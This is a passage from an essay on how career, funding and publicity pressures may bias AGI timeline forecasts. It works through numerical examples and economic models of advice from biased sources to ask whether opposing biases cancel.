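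Fear of rivals can have a similar effect. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million trying to create AI with a new kind of computer. Worried American companies formed a research consortium, and the US Defense Department started its own programme, whose goals included self-navigating tanks. The Japanese project missed many of its targets. As it wound down in 1992, some American computer scientists told the *New York Times* privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more money from their own government.

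Taylor also thought that AI researchers punished doubt. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the techniques of the day could not produce general intelligence, and he recalled that his colleagues in AI at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Taylor saw a milder version in 2018, when prominent researchers told Gary Marcus that he should offer solutions instead of just criticising deep learning. She argued that if critics must bring their own plan for building AGI, the public will only hear from people who have one. This was her weakest example. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers she quoted, objected that she had left out context, and she added a note saying that some of Marcus's critics were arguing for later dates.

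Scott Alexander disliked Taylor's use of "scam" and "lie" because she mostly meant people sincerely reporting biased conclusions. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits. His main objection was that she had considered only bias toward short timelines. He compared this to calling the Democratic Party a scam because its supporters had seen its advertisements, without asking whether Republicans had seen any. He thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay to "prove" a bias toward long timelines, so hers should not change anyone's mind.

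Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying. She pointed out that courts hear cases even though a lawyer can argue for anything, because some cases are stronger than others. She accepted that people also drift toward mainstream opinion, which at the time meant fairly long timelines, but said that newly discovered pressures do not negate the ones already found.

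Taylor was right about that. A founder's forecast, exaggerated to impress investors, doesn't become more accurate because a professor elsewhere is timid. But she also made a claim about the overall direction of the error, which required comparing the pressures in both directions. An honest essay that covered only the AI winters and researchers who understate AI's abilities would have lacked the same comparison.

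Alexander suggested comparing the pressures by surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Nobody seems to have done this. A good survey would ask about particular audiences, since a researcher might be embarrassed to say 2030 in a faculty meeting and 2060 at a safety institute. It could ask how much criticism she would expect from each audience if her date turned out to be five years too early, and how much if it was five years too late. The ratio of the two answers would give a rough idea of how far she was shading her date. Like other surveys, this one would miss motivated reasoning.

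### Stories that work in reverse

Alexander's complaint applies to many arguments about motives. In a later online discussion, people tried to explain why superforecasters saw less danger in AI than specialists did. One said that the specialists' job security and status depend on the danger being high. Another replied that AI developers' profits and status depend on the danger being low, and that the same argument would apply equally to experts on nuclear war or climate change. A third doubted that the specialists' job security depends on the danger, since people who work on AI risk have skills that many other employers want.

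A listener can also use such stories to dismiss everyone. One person who had been slow to worry about AI described hesitating to believe AI experts' warnings because the conclusion seemed too convenient for people who had chosen that career, and outsiders' warnings because outsiders seemed not to know enough to be worried.

People can also read cynical motives into a publication's timing. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 post by a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of intellectual tasks to all of them in under three years. It appeared about two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic could say that Open Philanthropy had held the work back until early dates became respectable. Someone who had observed the team replied that the work had taken part of 2021 and nearly all of 2022. They also doubted that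 an organisation as dysfunctional as the cynic imagined could notice a change in public mood and act on it within two months.

If forecasters have plausible motives to favor both early and late dates, pointing out either motive doesn't show that it biased them. A motive becomes evidence of bias when it predicts something that the opposite motive doesn't. If job security makes AI safety specialists overstate the danger, for example, specialists with a permanent post in another subject should see less danger than those without one who have read the same papers. But a plausible motive on one side doesn't rule out bias on the other. Witnesses on both sides of a lawsuit may have reasons to shade the truth, and sometimes all of them do.

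### What cancellation requires

The argument that the two kinds of pressure cancel has four premises:

- Some pressures push forecasts earlier and others push them later.
- The two kinds are about equally strong.
- They reach the reader in equal measure.
- They combine by simple addition, so that a push of five years one way undoes a push of five years the other way.

Few people dispute the first premise, but forecasters with large incentives can still make only small errors, as the company leaders did in Todd's comparison. If all the pressures have effects that small, readers don't need to correct for them, whether or not they cancel.

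There is less agreement about whether the two kinds of pressure are equally strong. A member of the safety community, commenting on the Open Philanthropy post, thought that selection effects and bias definitely push that community toward near dates. The commenter thought that people in general are pushed toward distant dates because they avoid ideas that seem weird, don't want to sound like crackpots, like to sound like sober sceptics, and know little about the history of technology. The commenter suspected that the pressures toward distant dates were stronger overall, although this varied from person to person, and that the two kinds mostly cancelled only in rare individuals.

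This is an impression that no measurement directly supports. Forecasts have often underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise, as the commenter would expect, but honest forecasters surprised by the pace of progress would have made the same error. Knowing little about the history of technology can make people's dates too late, and a reader should allow for that, but it isn't an incentive and gives no reason to think anyone is deliberately adjusting a forecast.

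The comment was part of an argument about funding. Another participant had the "deeply concerning impression" that Open Philanthropy, and funders in general, had timelines two or three times as long as those of the median safety researcher. The participant suspected that funders ignored the gap because they assumed that people who join the safety field are already optimistic about how far AI can go. The participant argued that funders are selected too, because foundations choose competent generalists who like economic arguments and are slow to change their minds when a specialist gives them a technical reason to. Each group therefore had an explanation for the other's dates, but neither explanation is enough to work out how much to correct for either effect.

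Not knowing which bias is stronger doesn't show that the two are equal, though treating them as equal may be a fair starting point. Some people think this is the sensible approach. In a debate about whether to slow AI down, one participant saw no compelling reason to assume that either side was more prone to denial.

Suppose a forecast has a median of 10 years and a log-spread of 1, which gives AGI about an 11% chance of arriving within three years. You think pressure may have moved the median, but you don't know which way, and you would not be surprised if it were off by a factor of two. Because your doubts are symmetrical, the median should stay at 10 years, but the spread should widen to about 1.2. This raises the chance of AGI within three years to 16%, and the chance that it takes more than 33 years rises by the same amount. Someone who believes that the pressures cancel exactly would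 leave the spread at 1 and miss both changes.

Even if the pressures balance at one time, they may not stay balanced. AI researchers shunned Dreyfus in 1965 for doubting the field's methods. After the AI winters, a researcher risked ridicule for talking about human-level machines. Yudkowsky thinks the pressure changed direction again after ChatGPT. If so, forecasts from 2015 and 2026 need different corrections, even when they come from the same person.

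The third premise fails for most readers because they do not hear from everyone equally. *AI 2027* had its own website with elaborate animations, and someone made a YouTube video about it. A participant in the discussion of whether to "chill out" in 2028 thought that outsiders would see such things and assume that safety researchers consider 2027 to 2029 a reasonable median. A footnote in the scenario said that its authors' medians were somewhat later, but few people who hear about a forecast read its footnotes.

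Some of this publicity has a justification. If AGI arrives in three years, governments need to act now, whereas if it takes 20 they will have time to prepare. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015) that extra work does the most good where little will otherwise get done, and that less will get done before an early arrival than before a late one. A safety researcher may therefore spend most of her time on an early scenario she thinks is unlikely. Anyone who guesses her forecast from her work will think she expects AGI much sooner than she does.

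Another participant replied that this doesn't explain why early forecasts spread so well. People share them because they are exciting, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if this gave them exactly the attention a careful planner would. The participant recommended first correcting for popularity and then deciding how much extra attention the early scenarios deserve. Many people also hear "a 10% chance by 2027" as either "it won't happen" or "it will happen in 2027".

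### A case in which everyone agrees

The easiest way to test the fourth premise is with invented numbers. Suppose every AI researcher privately holds the same belief, with a median of 10 years and a log-spread of 1. Half of them expect three times as much criticism for a forecast that is a year too early as for one that is a year too late, so they report their 75th percentile, 19.6 years. The other half face the opposite penalties and report their 25th percentile, 5.1 years. The two pressures are equally strong, but one adds 9.6 years and the other takes off only 4.9.

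The plain average of 5.1 and 19.6 is 12.4 years, which is more than two years too late. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 10 years. This is the right answer because one pressure multiplies the true number of years by about 1.96 and the other divides it by the same factor. The method works only if the reader hears from both groups equally.

| Share of the forecasts that say 5.1 years | Plain average | Geometric mean | Median |
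|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.3 years | 13.1 years | 19.6 years |
| 50% | 12.4 years | 10.0 years | anywhere from 5.1 to 19.6 |
| 70% | 9.5 years | 7.6 years | 5.1 years |

If 70% of the forecasts are 5.1 years, the geometric mean is 7.6, more than two years too early. The plain average happens to be nearly right because its bias toward late dates largely offsets the excess of early forecasts. The median, which most surveys report, is the least accurate. It jumps from 19.6 years to 5.1 as the share of early forecasts passes one half. Real forecasters differ in their beliefs and in the pressures on them, so a real median would move more smoothly, but it would still depend heavily on who replied.

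The pressures could also balance exactly across a profession and still mislead everyone in it. Someone at a safety institute where 90% of colleagues say 5.1 years would get 5.8 years by taking the geometric mean of their colleagues' forecasts. A university lecturer, 80% of whose colleagues say 19.6 years, would get 15. If the two met, they would probably argue about the evidence, even though all their colleagues privately agree with one another.

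The two pressures cancel better when both act on the same person. Suppose a researcher's university penalizes her 3 units of embarrassment for each year her forecast is too early and 1 for each year it is too late, while her safety institute does the reverse. Her total penalty is then 4 units per year in either direction, so her best report is her honest median, 10 years. But her expected penalty is about 45 units, whereas a colleague who answered only to the university and reported 19.6 years would expect about 25. If she can avoid both penalties by declining to give a date, she may well do so. Public forecasts would then come disproportionately from people who feel only one of the pressures.

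Even when the average is right, the reader has lost information. The experts actually agree completely, but she sees one group saying 5 years and another saying nearly 20, and she may reasonably conclude that the evidence is conflicting and that preparations can wait until the experts agree.

She also can't easily work back from a shaded forecast to the belief behind it. Under the university's penalties, a researcher with a median of 10 years and a log-spread of 1 would report 19.6 years, and so would a more confident one with a median of 14 years and a log-spread of 0.5. An honest researcher whose median is 19.6 years would report the same number.

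Reported forecasts can also change when nobody's median does. Suppose new evidence makes everyone more certain, cutting the log-spread from 1 to 0.5 and leaving the median at 10 years. The late group now says 14 years and the early group says 7.1. Their simple average falls from 12.4 years to 10.6, and journalists might report that experts expect AGI sooner.

### Hearing from two biased advisers

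Economists who study biased advice are more hopeful, because in their models the listener uses a better method than averaging. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts consider advisers who can hide evidence but can't forge it. Suppose there are ten test results, six suggesting that AGI is near and four suggesting that it is far away. A company founder shows you only the six, and a sceptic shows you only the four. You see all ten, even if you don't allow for either person's bias, because each result helps one of them.

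You might not need the sceptic. If you know there are ten results, and the founder, who wants to seem close to AGI, shows you six, you can assume the other four are bad for his case. Milgrom and Roberts show that a reader this well informed and suspicious can get the truth from one biased source. Competition between advisers matters most to readers who are less informed or less suspicious, and it helps them reliably only when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed or when some adviser wants the reader to do well.

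Much of what people say about timelines can't be checked, so it needs a different model. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, and an adviser knows the date but wants you to plan for one five years later. If he gave exact dates, you would subtract five years, so he would add ten, and soon you would learn nothing from his dates.

He can still be believable if he is vague. Suppose he says only "within 15 years" or "later than that", and you plan for the middle of the range, 7.5 or 32.5 years. If the true date is 15 years away, he would like you to plan for 20, which is equally far from both. If it is sooner, he prefers 7.5 to 32.5, and if it is later, he prefers 32.5, so he has no reason to lie. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out this kind of solution in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In this example, an adviser who wanted to shift your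 plans by 12.5 years or more could tell you nothing useful.

A second adviser might also know when AGI will arrive but want you to plan for a date five years too early. If both advisers speak at the same time, the first can truthfully tell you whether AGI will arrive within 10 years, and the second whether it will take more than 40. Neither gains by lying, so you learn which of three periods the date falls in. Your typical error (root mean square) is 14.4 years with no advice, 8.8 with one adviser and 7.0 with both.

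Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a fuller version in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), in which the advisers speak one after the other. They found that consulting a second expert helps if the two lean in opposite directions, but adds nothing if they lean the same way. If the experts can rebut each other, the listener may be able to learn the whole truth. In this model, someone who has heard from one AI company head gains nothing by hearing from another, but would gain from hearing a sceptic, even one whose bias is already known.

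These results depend on conditions that AI forecasting meets only partly. Krishna and Morgan assume that the experts know the answer, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Two company heads may each know something that the other doesn't, so in practice hearing from the second is useful. The listener also has to know which way each adviser leans and roughly how far. That is fairly easy with a chip company, but harder with Sacks, whose interests push in both directions, or with a safety researcher who dreads AGI and also gains from alarm about it.

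Milgrom and Roberts' result for naive readers holds only if each side has access to the facts that favour it. Suppose two of the four results pointing to a late date come from a company's private tests. The founder won't mention them, and the sceptic doesn't have access to them, so you will see six results for an early date and only two for a late one. Outsiders are in a similar position with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, though they can't tell which way it points.

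Some people also keep evidence for early dates private. Taylor's essay began with an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years and said many of its reasons were secret, because publishing them would help others build it sooner. A colleague of hers called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. Commenters defended the practice. If a researcher expects AGI soon because she thinks two existing techniques would fit together well, explaining her reasoning could prompt somebody to combine them. One commenter pointed out that in the early days of nuclear physics it was sensible to keep quiet about whether a bomb was possible.

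In Milgrom and Roberts' model, a listener assumes that whatever an adviser hides must be bad for his case. That inference fails when the adviser has some other reason to hide it. The organisation's secrets might have been excellent evidence or nothing at all, and a sceptical reader would reasonably give them little weight. This kind of secrecy also tilts the published debate toward late dates, because people who see a flaw in the technical arguments for early AGI can publish it, while some who see a new reason to believe those arguments keep quiet. One commenter pointed out that Taylor would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the arguments convincing.

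Another commenter proposed a compromise in which a forecaster publishes her whole spread of dates and says how much of it rests on reasons she won't share and how much on public ones, such as past rates of progress. Readers would at least know how much they were taking on trust. It would also help if someone both sides trust could look at the private reasons.

### Believing the opposite

In 2019, Alexander warned against believing the reverse of a claim because its source seems biased, using the proverb that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". He could name a field, such as religion, where people might be biased toward thinking that AI will never happen, but that wouldn't show that it will happen soon. Taylor agreed, and said she wasn't inferring from businesses being wrong that the opposite was right.

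The arithmetic supports them both. If a founder usually says AGI is near whatever the truth, but says it slightly more often when it is near, his statement should slightly raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it is near. If he would say it equally often in both cases, the estimate shouldn't change. It should fall only if he would say "near" more often when AGI is far away. That could happen if, say, only struggling companies made bold promises, but the reader would need evidence of that pattern, not just evidence that he has a motive to say "near".

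A biased source can shift your estimate in the direction opposite to its bias by claiming less than you expected. Suppose a founder would say "two years" 80% of the time if AGI were near and 50% of the time if it were far away, would say "ten years" 15% and 40% of the time, and would otherwise decline to answer. If you start at 50% and he says "two years", the chance that AGI is near rises to 62%. If he says "ten years", it falls to 27%, even though ten years would sound early from almost anyone else.

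If you discount a source completely, you return to what you believed before you heard it. For many people that belief was "probably not in my lifetime", which they had never examined. A reader who dismisses company heads' forecasts because of the heads' incentives, and ends up at 2070, has gone back to a date she probably absorbed from other people who had pressures of their own, so her position isn't neutral.

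### Arguing from the evidence directly

The commenter who thought the pressures toward later dates were stronger still preferred, on important questions, to reason about the subject itself rather than guess which biases are strongest and how much to correct for them. This is good advice when the evidence is open to inspection. For example, if anyone can check how long a task AI can complete, it doesn't matter whether the person who points it out owns shares in Nvidia.

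When Kokotajlo reworked the spreadsheet behind Cotra's forecast, he found that his biggest disagreement with her was about how much computation developers would need to train AGI. He then wrote an essay describing five things developers could build with a trillion times more computation, so that people could argue about whether any of them would be AGI. Readers could join that argument without knowing his motives or Cotra's.

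However, by 2023 Kokotajlo was still hoping for the vigorous debate he had meant to start. In the discussion of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he and its author were again far apart on the same input. The author's median was 10^36 operations, using 2020's algorithms. Kokotajlo used a figure more than three million times smaller, changed some other settings, and got a runaway acceleration in mid-2028, about when he had already expected it. Readers could not look up either figure. Reasoning directly about the subject had shown where the two men disagreed, but each still had to rely on his own judgement on that point, and a motive could have influenced either of them.

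Taylor objected to this advice, arguing that nobody can assess the technical arguments in isolation. Which papers a person reads, and how accurate they are, depends on what other people choose to publish and recommend. She thought this was especially true for people without AI expertise. She also pointed out that the date of AGI depends partly on what people decide to do, so it isn't a purely technical question.

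Her objection is strongest for a reader who relies on summaries. Suppose the reader checks every claim in an article about AI progress and finds them all correct, but the writer left out half of the relevant results. The reader will still get the wrong date, and reasoning more carefully about what the article included won't fix it. Knowing which way the writer leans would help her look for the results he had a reason to leave out. Once she has found them, knowing his motive won't help her estimate the date any further.
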